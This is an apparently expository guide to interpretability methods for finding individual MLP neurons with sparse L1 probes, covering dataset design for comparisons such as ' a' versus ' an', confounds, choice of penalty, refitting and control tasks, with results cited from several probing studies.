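When comparing predictions, the label can come from the text or from the model's output. If the text continues with " an" but the model gives " a" a much higher probability, the text label is " an" and the model label is " a". The model's output is the better label for finding neurons that contribute to its choice. Keeping only the examples where both labels agree avoids the problem but leaves less data. A neuron selected this way may also track the word after the article. The model has to anticipate that word to choose between " a" and " an", so a neuron that responds to breakfast foods could separate the two if " an egg" is common in the examples. Gurnee and colleagues mentioned probing for properties of the output, such as whether the next token is a verb, but left it to future work. A later section describes a single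 neuron that researchers have tied to the prediction of " an".

In a context comparison, the current token is the same in every example, so its identity can't help the probe. For example, "return" is a keyword in many programming languages, and Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 1B that activates on it only in Go code. They first probed for the programming language of whole files, using each neuron's average activation over a file, and then broke the activations down by token.

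*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) fixes the current token at " the" and its position halfway through the context window of GPT-2 Small, then estimates from the model's weights how much each earlier word would raise or lower the input to each first-layer neuron. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English: words such as "favour" and "London" shift its input in one direction, and words such as "favor" and "Texas" shift it in the other. The method uses the weights and a single sample text instead of a probe, but it has the same control as a context comparison, because with the token and position fixed, only the surrounding text can explain a difference in activation.

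### Why reading comparisons are often too easy

In a reading comparison, the embedding already identifies the token, so a probe can separate A from B even if the model has no neuron devoted to either. Gurnee and colleagues gave the same reason for failing to find small sets of neurons for prefixes and suffixes, but they did not test it.

Other evidence suggests that the explanation is too broad. The same study probed for plain-text features, such as whether a token starts with a space or consists of digits. These are also properties of single tokens, but they are not among its negative results, and the smallest models seemed to represent some of them with fewer neurons than larger models did.

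Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of one to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. They found 5,351 detectors in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, covering over 10,000 tokens in total. Larger models had more detectors, and only models with at least 13 billion parameters had many in the first layer. The largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues probed has 6.9 billion parameters, so scale may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

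Even a model with many token detectors may have none that separates a given pair. Most of the detectors in OPT respond to several variants of one word. One responds to " title", " titles" and "Title", and another to " he", " him" and " himself". The second would not help separate " he" from " him", although it is among the clearest single-word neurons in the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurately a probe can predict labels from word identity alone. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising words. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A reading comparison of two tokens is a task of this kind, because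 the label depends only on which word the model has read, so high accuracy shows only that the probe can identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang's control is more useful for a prediction comparison, where the last token the model has read may be enough to predict which of the two tokens comes next. One can assign each distinct preceding token a random label, A or B, and fit the same probe. If the probe does about as well with random labels as with real ones, it may be relying on a memorised list of preceding words. The control can also affect the choice of layer. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger gap in accuracy between real and random labels (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may score higher because word identity is easier to read from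 it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorisation, since learning a language involves a great deal of it. The objection partly applies here, because English speakers have to learn that "hour" takes "an" despite its spelling, and a neuron that responds to such exceptions would be part of how the model chooses an article. The random-label control is therefore better used to interpret the selected neurons than to discard a probe.

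### The compound-word experiment

The best model for a dataset that avoids these problems is a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for neurons that respond to a pair of words, such as "social security", but not to either word alone. They started with the thousand most frequent alphabetical word pairs in the test set of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They then dropped every pair in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, because these would have made the task too easy. From the rest they picked by hand 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, including "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure".

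For each pair XY, the design called for these short sequences, each 24 tokens long:

- 2,000 that end in XY, such as "social security"
- 4,000 that end in X and a different word, such as "social media"
- 4,000 that end in a different word and Y, such as "national security"

The probe used the activations at the last token of each sequence. The full dataset has 167,959 sequences, but 21 complete sets of 10,000 would contain 210,000, so some pairs presumably had fewer than 10,000 examples.

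The two kinds of negative example make it impossible to solve the task from one word. A neuron that fires whenever the current token is "security" fires on all 2,000 positive examples but also on 4,000 negatives, so only a third of the sequences that trigger it contain the pair. The same is true of a neuron that fires whenever the previous token is "social". If the only negatives were ones like "national security", the "social" neuron would separate the classes perfectly, and one might mistake it for a neuron that detects the pair.

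A probe with two neurons can still separate XY from the negative examples even if neither neuron responds specifically to the pair. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the previous word is X, the other outputs 1 when the current word is Y, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Their sum is 2 on XY and 1 on every negative example, so a linear probe with a threshold of 1.5 can separate the classes. An L1 probe that selects several neurons on this dataset has therefore not necessarily found a neuron for "social security", so one has to check each neuron alone.

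Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that separated the token pair from the negative examples almost perfectly. On a much wider sample of text, however, these neurons also fired on many different, unrelated word sequences. Looking only at the strongest activations would have hidden much of this variety, and which activations are strongest also depends on the text searched. For example, one neuron in Pythia 70M fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 top examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

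For "social security", the study summed the activations of three neurons from one layer. Each neuron also fired on many other things, sometimes more strongly than on the pair, but the sum separated "social security" almost completely from all other token combinations in the sample. Each neuron responds to a different collection of unrelated sequences, so the pair is nearly the only input that activates all three strongly.

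The experiment does not show that the lasso would find these neurons, because the study mainly selected neurons by searching for the best small subset and by repeatedly refitting and pruning the probe. The L1 ranking was one of several methods it compared. The authors also called the task easy because the negatives were only pairs that share a word with XY, not all possible word sequences.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* repeated the design in 2026 on newer models and 1,500 word pairs, with 1,600 positive examples and 800 negatives of each type per pair. It used L2-penalised probes and measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, probes on one neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and probes on eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99.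 The text that most strongly activated the best single neuron for each pair contained that pair in 0.0% of cases for Gemma 3 4B and 0.6% for Qwen 3 4B. A neuron can therefore score well against carefully chosen negatives and still respond most strongly to something else. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token, the text that most strongly activated the best neurons in those small MLPs contained the pair in 20.1% of cases.

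The first MLP layer in Pythia depends only on the current token, so it can detect Y but cannot distinguish XY from another word followed by Y. If a probe on that layer does better than a Y detector on held-out data, that suggests an error in the dataset or the code. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which introduces a language model built for Tamil, used the same kind of baseline. Its probes had to identify 300 Tamil words of at least two tokens, each sharing its last token with another candidate. At the embedding layer, where only the last token is available, accuracy was 0.63 for the Tamil model and 0.69 for Gemma models, exactly the best that the last token alone allows. Higher accuracy in a later layer would have to come from the earlier tokens.

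### Which negatives to include

Gurnee and colleagues explain the choice of negatives with a hypothetical neuron for politicians. If the positives are politicians' names and the negatives are other people's names, the neuron cannot be distinguished from one for anything political, which would also fire on "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, it cannot be distinguished from one for people in general, because few random tokens are names. A mixture of other people's names and political text that names nobody would rule out both alternatives.

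In a two-token comparison, B supplies all the negatives, so the probe learns only what distinguishes A from B. If A is " Paris" and B is " banana", a neuron for capital cities, France, proper nouns or travel writing could separate them. Replacing " banana" with " London" rules out the neuron for capitals and probably the one for proper nouns, and using " Lyon" would rule out the one for France. Choosing a B that is similar to A therefore gives a more specific result. There may also be no neuron that separates two similar tokens well, which is informative too.

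Even a well-chosen B leaves some alternative explanations of what the selected neurons respond to. A third set of examples, drawn from ordinary text that contains neither token, shows what else activates these neurons. It is best not to fit the probe on this set. Adding it to the negatives would train the probe to separate A from everything else, and the probe could then ignore the neurons that distinguish A from B in particular.

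### Topic and position

The condition for the first neuron to enter the probe shows how much a difference in topic matters. With equal numbers of A and B, the first neuron is the one with the largest difference between its average activations on the two tokens. Suppose that neuron $j$ responds only to the type of document. Let $m_{jc}$ be its average activation in documents of type $c$, and let $q_c^{\text{A}}$ and $q_c^{\text{B}}$ be the shares of the A and B examples that come from that type. Then

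$$\bar a_j^{\text{A}} - \bar a_j^{\text{B}} = \sum_c \big(q_c^{\text{A}} - q_c^{\text{B}}\big)\, m_{jc}.$$

Suppose one neuron outputs 1 in legal text and 0 elsewhere. If 70% of the A examples and 20% of the B examples come from legal text, its mean output is 0.5 higher on A than on B. A second neuron detects token A itself, and outputs 0.4 on every A example and 0 on every B example, so its mean output is 0.4 higher on A. The L1 probe selects the legal neuron first, even though the second neuron separates the tokens perfectly.

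When A and B have the same share of each document type, every term in the sum is zero, so the legal neuron has the same mean activation for both. The probe can then no longer select the legal neuron just because one token appears more often in legal text. If the token neuron fires more weakly in legal text, though, the probe can still use the legal neuron to correct for that.

The same formula applies if $c$ stands for the last token the model has read, so it is useful to match examples on that token when comparing predictions. Each example in which " an" follows " was" is paired with one in which " a" follows " was". Activations in Pythia's first MLP layer depend only on the last token, so every neuron there has exactly the same average on both labels, and an L1 probe selects no neurons at any positive $\lambda$. In deeper layers, the probe has to use information from the earlier text.

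A passage that ends in "social security" is more likely to be about pensions than one that ends in "national security". Gurnee and colleagues thought such correlations probably made their classification task easier. Taking both kinds of example from the same source, or the same document where possible, reduces this difference in topic.

Position can confound a probe in the same way. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT models whose activation depends mainly on a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten such neurons covered all positions. If A tends to occur near the start of documents, as "Abstract" does in scientific papers, a probe may select one of these neurons. The start-of-text marker needs particular care because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. Voita and colleagues excluded it when they looked for token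 detectors.

With fixed-length sequences, position cannot separate the classes. In the compound-word dataset, for example, the probe always reads the 24th token. This leaves only 23 tokens of earlier text as context, so a neuron that responds to the topic only after a longer passage may stay inactive. The sequences can be longer, provided that they all have the same length.

### Class balance and data splits

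The tokens " a" and " an" differ greatly in frequency, as do most pairs of tokens. With nine examples of " a" for each " an", a probe that always predicts " a" is 90% accurate without using any neurons. The simplest remedy is to discard examples of the more common token until the numbers match. Gurnee and colleagues kept the imbalance but gave the two classes equal total weight in the loss.

Weighting also makes the penalty easier to compare across datasets. If $\pi$ is the share of token A, each example of A gets a weight of $1/(2\pi)$ and each example of B a weight of $1/(2(1-\pi))$. The average weight is still 1, and the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ in $\lambda_{\max}$ becomes ¼, as it would with equal numbers. But the weights do not add information, so if there are only 50 examples of the rarer token, a few unusual ones can still determine which neurons the probe selects.

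It is safer to put all the examples from a document in either the training set or the test set, because occurrences of a token in the same document share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. If a random split puts them in both sets, a neuron that responds to features of the document will appear to generalise. It is also safer to remove near-copies before splitting, such as the licence texts at the top of many code files. Limiting the number of examples per document helps too, since a thousand occurrences from ten documents provide much less evidence than a thousand from a thousand different documents.

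Gurnee and colleagues used a similar limit in their datasets on facts about people, where no name appeared more than three times. This made the probe more likely to find a neuron for athletes in general, for example, instead of one for a particular athlete. They also recorded activations only at the surname, so that first names would reveal less about gender. For a comparison of " a" with " an", the equivalent of limiting names is to hold out some of the words that follow the article. If " an example" and " an hour" appear only in the training set, good test results on " an onion" and " an island" cannot come from neurons for the two training phrases.

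### Precision and recall as clues

With a threshold on its activation, a single neuron becomes a classifier whose errors say something about what it represents. Let TP be the number of A examples on which it fires, FN the number of A examples on which it does not, and FP the number of other examples on which it fires. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

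High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs and found a neuron that fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label. With probes for verbs, they found a neuron that fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. In a comparison of " bank" with " shore", a neuron that fires on only some of the " bank" examples and none of the " shore" examples may respond to banks that lend money and not to river banks.

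All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as expected of neurons that fire on many unrelated sequences. But precision also depends on the negatives in the dataset. If a neuron fires on 95% of A examples and 1% of all others, its precision in a balanced dataset is $0.95/(0.95 + 0.01)$, or 99%. In ordinary text where one token in 10,000 is A, the same neuron fires on about 100 other tokens for every A, and its precision falls below 1%. Recall does not depend on the balance of classes, as long as the A examples are typical of the text.

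Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 on the probing dataset, but in the raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score. For a pair of tokens, one would notice this problem in the third set of examples, from ordinary text, as long as one counts activations instead of comparing averages.

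### A checklist for " a" and " an"

The steps below are for a prediction comparison in Pythia.

1. Check that " a" and " an", each with its leading space, are single entries in the model's vocabulary, and exclude "A", "An" and forms without a space.
2. Collect sequences of equal length that end just before the article, with at most a few from each document. Remove near-copies.
3. Record the activations at the last token of each sequence, after the nonlinearity. The article itself must not be part of the input.
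4. Label each example by the article in the text, and note which of the two the model considers more likely. Keep the examples where they agree, and set the others aside to see which label the selected neurons follow.
5. For each last token, such as " was" or " with", keep equal numbers of " a" and " an" examples. Where possible, take both from the same type of document.
6. Split the data by document, then remove from the training set every example whose article precedes one of the words reserved for testing. Repeat the matching within each part.
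7. Fit the probe on the first MLP layer. It should select nothing. If it does select neurons, look for mistakes in the matching or in the positions of the recorded activations.
8. Fit the probe on the deeper layers, and compute precision and recall on the test set for each selected neuron by itself.
9. Run the selected neurons on ordinary text, including places where no article follows, and count what activates them. Read examples from the whole range of activations as well as the strongest ones.

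## From the penalised fit to a short list of neurons

The list of neurons that an L1 probe selects depends on the penalty strength and the scale of the activations. The following procedure produces a single list.

1. Divide the documents into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Put the neurons on a common scale, usually by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Compute both on the training set, and drop neurons that never vary.
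3. Fit the L1 probe on the training set at 50 to 100 values of $\lambda$, from $\lambda_{\max}$ down to about a hundredth of it.
4. At each $\lambda$, refit a probe on the neurons with non-zero coefficients, and plot its validation accuracy against the number of neurons.
5. Choose a point on this curve by a rule fixed in advance, such as the fewest neurons that come within one percentage point of the best accuracy.
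6. Refit the probe on the chosen neurons, with a small L2 penalty instead of the L1 penalty.
7. Measure this final probe once on the test set, and compare it with probes on random neurons and probes trained on control labels.

### Scaling the activations

If a neuron's activations were ten times as large, a coefficient one tenth the size would give the same predictions and incur one tenth of the penalty. An L1 probe therefore tends to select neurons with large activations. Dividing neuron $j$'s activations by $s_j$ is equivalent to changing that neuron's penalty from $\lambda|w_j|$ to $\lambda s_j|w_j|$. Every choice of scale, including no scaling, gives some neurons a lower penalty than others.

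In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) compared lasso fits on a dataset called triazines, using either standardised features or each feature divided by its largest absolute value. The five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling.

The theory concerns features that are either 0 or 1, which is a fair approximation for a neuron that fires only occasionally. If the feature equals 1 in a share $q$ of the examples, its variance is $q - q^2$, which is small when $q$ is close to 0. Standardising divides each feature by the square root of its variance, so it enlarges the activations of neurons that rarely fire.

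The table shows the three invented neurons from the earlier example and a fourth, which fires on a single example of A. None of the four fires on B. The last three columns give the size of $g_j$ when all coefficients are zero. This is also the $\lambda$ below which the neuron could enter the model if it were the only one.

| Neuron | Examples of A on which it fires | No scaling | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by variance |
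|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.200 | 0.408 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.035 | 0.503 |

Neuron 3 has an eighth of neuron 1's value without scaling and more than a quarter after standardising. Dividing by the variance overcorrects for this purpose, because it gives neuron 4 about 60% of neuron 1's value based on one example.

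Larsson and Wallin found the same trade-off in lasso regression with a squared loss. As a useful binary feature becomes more unbalanced, the chance that the lasso selects it tends to zero without scaling and to one with variance scaling. With standardising, it tends to the chance of selecting a feature that has no effect. In a simulation with 1,000 features, 20 of which had equal true effects, the unscaled lasso consistently missed the one that had the same value in 99% of the observations. Scaling made the lasso more likely to select such features, but it also made their coefficients noisier.

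A reasonable default is to standardise activations and keep only neurons that fire on a minimum number of training examples, such as ten. Without that minimum, a neuron that responds to one odd document can look more useful than it is. Neurons are best ranked by their standardised coefficients, because these measure the change in log-odds for a typical change in activation. Converting the coefficients back to the original units divides each one by its $s_j$, which can reverse the order of two neurons.

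Another option is to scale each neuron by its effect on the residual stream. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to look for MLP neurons that predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination. Each neuron's feature was the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. This reduces the influence of a neuron that fires strongly but has small output weights. But a length has no sign, so the probe can't distinguish a positive activation from an equally large negative one. This matters in gated MLP layers, where activations can have either sign.

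### Why the best-predicting λ keeps too many neurons

The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one that predicts held-out examples best. This tends not to produce a short list of neurons, because $\lambda$ controls both which neurons enter the fit and how far their coefficients shrink. Weakening the penalty improves the predictions by restoring the coefficients of useful neurons, but it also lets in useless ones.

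A simplified calculation shows the size of the problem. Take a layer of 2,048 uncorrelated neurons, of which five have strong effects and the rest have none. With a squared loss, the lasso applies soft thresholding to each unpenalised coefficient separately. If sampling noise gives each of those coefficients a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the threshold is $t\sigma$, the expected squared error in units of $\sigma^2$ is

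$$R(t) = 5(1+t^2) + 2{,}043 \cdot 2\big[(1+t^2)\,\Phi(-t) - t\,\varphi(t)\big],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The $5t^2$ comes from shrinking the five useful neurons, and the part with the square brackets comes from useless neurons that pass the threshold. The first row below is the threshold with the lowest $R$, and the second is the threshold at which one useless neuron passes on average.

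| Threshold | Useless neurons kept | Error of the penalised probe | Error after an unpenalised refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.38\sigma$ | 36 | 41 | 270 |
| $3.49\sigma$ | 1 | 66 | 19 |

Choosing $\lambda$ by how well the penalised probe predicts gives a list of about 41 neurons, of which 36 are noise. The stricter threshold gives a much better list but worse predictions, because it shrinks the five good coefficients further. Refitting removes this shrinkage, and the stricter threshold is then clearly better. Plotting the accuracy of the refitted probes, as in step 4, therefore avoids much of the problem.

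When two tokens are easy to separate, held-out loss can favour a weaker penalty even if the list of neurons stays the same. In the invented example with three neurons, the L1 probe contains only neuron 1 at both $\lambda = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. It classifies 90% of the examples correctly at both values, but its average logistic loss falls from 0.55 to 0.34 because the larger coefficient makes its correct predictions more confident. Accuracy, in contrast, may be flat over a wide range of $\lambda$, which leaves the choice open.

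Dalvi and colleagues ran into this with their elastic-net probes, which minimised

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $l_i$ is the label of word $x_i$. In their grid of penalties for English parts of speech, accuracy was highest, at 94.01%, with no penalty at all. It was 93.40% with both penalties at $10^{-5}$, and 82.80% with $\lambda_1$ at $10^{-3}$ and no L2 penalty. Accuracy alone would have told them not to use an L1 penalty. They chose $10^{-5}$ for both by hand, as a compromise between accuracy and a clear ranking of neurons.

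Durrani and colleagues found that choosing by hand was cumbersome and error-prone, so they replaced it with a score. They ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights and then tested the trained probe with most of its inputs set to zero. The score is

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \alpha(A_t - A_b) - \beta(A_z - A_l).$$

$A_t$ is the accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons kept, and $A_b$ is the accuracy with only the bottom 20%. $A_z$ is the accuracy of an unregularised probe on all neurons, and $A_l$ is the accuracy of the regularised probe. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.5, the score is higher when the penalty concentrates the useful weight at the top of the ranking, and lower when regularisation reduces accuracy.

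The first part of the score counts for far more. For parts of speech in BERT, test accuracy was 90.16% with the top neurons and 16.86% with the bottom ones, which adds nearly 37 to the score, while losing a percentage point of overall accuracy lowers it by 0.5. Once no more than 20% of the neurons (about 2,000 in BERT) have non-zero weights, keeping the top 20% removes only neurons with zero weight, so $A_t$ equals $A_l$ and making the probe sparser doesn't raise the score. Someone who wants ten neurons should therefore compute $A_t$ and $A_b$ with ten neurons each.

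The score selected an L1 strength of 0.001 for parts of speech in BERT and 0.00001 for a harder syntactic task, so a value that worked in one study is a poor guide to another. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the hallucination study with $C$ fixed at 1.0. For 1,000 examples this means $\lambda = 0.001$, which would be a weak penalty on standardised activations, but the probe kept only 2 to 10 of 348,160 neurons. A likely reason is that the feature values are small, since each is one neuron's share of the output in a layer with 10,240 neurons.

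Using the same model family and quiz questions, Gao and colleagues kept about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while Cavus and colleagues kept 9. The studies labelled their examples differently, so we can't attribute the gap to the penalty alone. Neither number is the true count of neurons that track hallucination.

Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against number of neurons is better than reporting a single point. If one point is needed, the tolerance in step 5 can be based on the sampling error. With 400 independent validation examples and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/400}$, or 1.1 percentage points, and there is little reason to prefer a longer list that improves accuracy by less than this.

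### Refitting without the shrinkage

Refitting on the selected neurons alone, usually with ordinary logistic regression, removes the distortion that the L1 penalty causes in their coefficients.

For two tokens, however, the selected neurons often separate the classes perfectly, and then the unpenalised coefficients again grow without limit. This can happen even without perfect separation. In the invented example, neuron 1 misses 20 examples of A but never fires on B. A larger coefficient makes the probe more confident about the 80 examples on which neuron 1 fires and changes nothing for the others, so the best coefficient is infinite.

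Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\|w\|^2$ to the loss gives it a single finite minimum, because the penalty is strictly convex and grows faster than the loss can fall. For neuron 1, the coefficient is 5.77 at $\rho = 0.001$ and 3.56 at $\rho = 0.01$. Both probes make the same classifications, so the size of the coefficient reflects the choice of $\rho$ as well as the neuron. When the classes are separable, precision, recall and the difference in mean activation describe a neuron better than its refitted coefficient does.

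The L2 penalty should be small but not negligible. A large penalty would bring back the shrinkage that refitting was supposed to remove. As $\rho$ approaches zero on separable data, the probe approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends only on the few examples closest to it, so one mislabelled example can move it a long way.

Refitting can also make a poor list look good. Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking of neurons for English parts of speech in a translation model in two ways. In the first, called masking, they kept the trained probe and set all neurons except the selected ones to zero. In the second, they trained a new probe on only the selected neurons.

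| Neurons kept | Accuracy after masking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Masking shows that the original probe relied mostly on the top neurons, but retraining shows that the bottom-ranked neurons also carry most of the information. A masked probe's accuracy understates what the remaining neurons can do, because its coefficients were fitted with the missing neurons present. Retraining refits the coefficients, so the new probe can be accurate even when the neurons were badly chosen.

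### How many neurons were enough

To rank neurons, Dalvi and colleagues sorted them by absolute weight for each label and took the fewest that together made up a given percentage of the total weight. They then raised the percentage step by step, adding new neurons to the list as they appeared. With two tokens, each neuron has only one weight, so the method amounts to sorting the neurons by absolute weight.

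Only a couple of neurons made up 25% of the total weight for the names of months, compared with several dozen for nouns and verbs. This suggests that separating two closed-class words, such as " a" and " an", might take few neurons, although the study did not compare individual words.

To find the smallest useful set of neurons, Durrani and colleagues trained a probe on all of them, then retrained it on the top 1% of the ranking, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of the full probe's. The table gives their results for BERT, which has 9,984 dimensions across 13 layers. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random-label control task.

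| Task | Neurons kept | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, kept neurons | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, kept neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 96.04% | 95.86% | 14.45 | 31.68 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 95.01% | 94.99% | 16.30 | 29.19 |
| Syntactic supertags | 1,500 | 92.16% | 92.36% | 7.33 | 15.06 |

A supertag is a detailed label for a word's role in its sentence. The study used 1,272 supertags and only 44 part-of-speech labels, which may explain some of the difference in how many neurons the two tasks needed. It can't explain all of it, because the phrase-boundary task had only 22 labels and still needed 1,000 neurons.

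The length of the list also depends on the tolerance. For supertagging, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points shortened the list from 1,500 neurons to 698, while accuracy fell only from 92.36% to 91.73%. Many of the neurons on the longer list therefore added only a fraction of a point together.

These counts do not apply to MLP neurons, because the study's "neurons" include the outputs of whole transformer blocks. The 400 neurons also cover 44 labels, or about nine per label if none were shared, while a two-token probe separates only two classes. The more useful result is that most of the 9,984 dimensions were unnecessary for predicting these labels.

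### Controls for the selected neurons

Selectivity rises in all three rows of the table. For parts of speech, accuracy on the control task was about 82% with all neurons and 64% with the selected 400. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller probe memorises less. They are probably right, but it is weak evidence that they chose good neurons. A probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise, whichever neurons it uses, and this probe had to learn the control labels from neurons chosen for the real labels. A fairer control would select neurons again using the control labels.

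Choosing the penalty for good predictions does not ensure high selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found that the usual practice of regularising until training and test accuracy are similar was not enough. When they designed a linear probe for selectivity by limiting its weight matrix to rank 10, it lost 0.2 points of accuracy on parts of speech and gained 7 points of selectivity.

A control task that gives each token a random label doesn't work when the probe only has to tell which of two tokens the model has just read. Half of all draws give A and B different labels, which is the original task with the labels possibly swapped. The other half give both tokens the same label, so the probe needs no neurons. If the real task is easy, control accuracy is close to 100% in both cases, and selectivity (real-task accuracy minus control accuracy) is close to zero however good the neurons are.

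In a prediction comparison, a control can assign a fixed random label to each distinct preceding token, as described in the section on choosing examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that such labels are unlike natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but its control label never changes. Similarly, " was" can precede either " a" or " an", but the control always gives it the same label.

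Shuffling the labels avoids this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both kinds of control for probes on hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Both reused the penalty chosen for the real probe. Against shuffled labels, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not explain these results.

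For " a" and " an", one control is to shuffle the article labels among examples with the same last token. This keeps the number of each label after tokens such as " was" or " with", but breaks the link between the label and the rest of the sentence. The control is worth running twice, once with the real probe's $\lambda$ so that both probes have the same penalty, and once repeating every step, including the choice of $\lambda$, to show what accuracy and what list of neurons the procedure produces from shuffled labels.

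The shuffled data also give a rough lower limit for $\lambda$. With 1,000 balanced examples and standardised neurons, $g_j$ at the start of the path is random, with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{1000} = 0.016$. The largest of 2,048 such values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, or 0.056. A neuron that enters the real probe only at a smaller $\lambda$ may be no better than the neuron that does best by chance on shuffled data. This limit is somewhat strict, because useful neurons have already reduced the real probe's errors when later ones enter.

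### Testing on data that played no part in the selection

Held-out examples give a fair test of the final refit only if they played no part in selecting the neurons. Suppose that 100 examples have random labels, half A and half B, and that all of them are used to choose the ten neurons with the largest standardised mean differences out of 16,384 that carry no information. Adding up those ten neurons, with the right signs, would classify about 88% of the same examples correctly. Cross-validating a refit on the ten neurons would not reveal the mistake, because each held-out fold also helped to choose them. Scaling and selection therefore have to be repeated on the training examples of each fold. If one compares several layers, one should also choose the layer on the validation set, not the test set.

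Random neurons are an essential baseline. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes on BERT to distinguish words of one part of speech from an equal number of other words. Thirty random neurons averaged 81% accuracy, against 93% for the top thirty by L1 weight. With 100 neurons, the figures were 92% and 96%. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the selection is good, and the comparison with random neurons is most informative when the list is short.

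Gao and colleagues used the same kind of baseline for their hallucination neurons, comparing them with an equal number of random neurons. On quiz questions in Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons scored 76.9% and the random ones 62.0%. But on questions about invented things, the neurons selected in Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% of random neurons. This contradicts the paper's claim that the selected neurons did better in every model and setting. A list that passes this test on data like its training data can therefore still fail on a different kind of text.

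### How L1 compares with other selection rules

To save computation, Gurnee and colleagues first kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences. They then ranked these with their L1 method and retrained a logistic probe on the top $k$.

They compared this with several other rules, including ranking neurons by mean difference alone, by F-statistic and by mutual information. The F-statistic also accounts for variation within each class, and mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, including through nonlinear relationships. All three score each neuron separately, so they ignore overlap between neurons. Optimal sparse probing instead searches for the best set of $k$ neurons for a linear classifier with hinge loss, using an algorithm that can prove its answer optimal. In their experiments, the search considered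 only the top 50 neurons and stopped after 60 seconds.

The table shows some of the results. Each F1 score is an average over models and features, using the best layer for each. The row labelled "LR" is presumably the L1 probe, since no other rule on the study's list is a logistic regression with its own row.

| Selection rule | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 4 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
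| Random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe ("LR") | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 probe is slightly worse than the other informed rules at finding a single neuron and slightly better at finding eight. This is expected because an L1 coefficient measures what a neuron adds to the others in the probe. The neuron with the largest coefficient may not be the best one on its own, but a group chosen jointly is less redundant. The performance gaps are small, though, and the mean difference takes a fraction of the time to compute. It makes sense to start with the mean difference when looking for one neuron and to use the L1 probe for groups.

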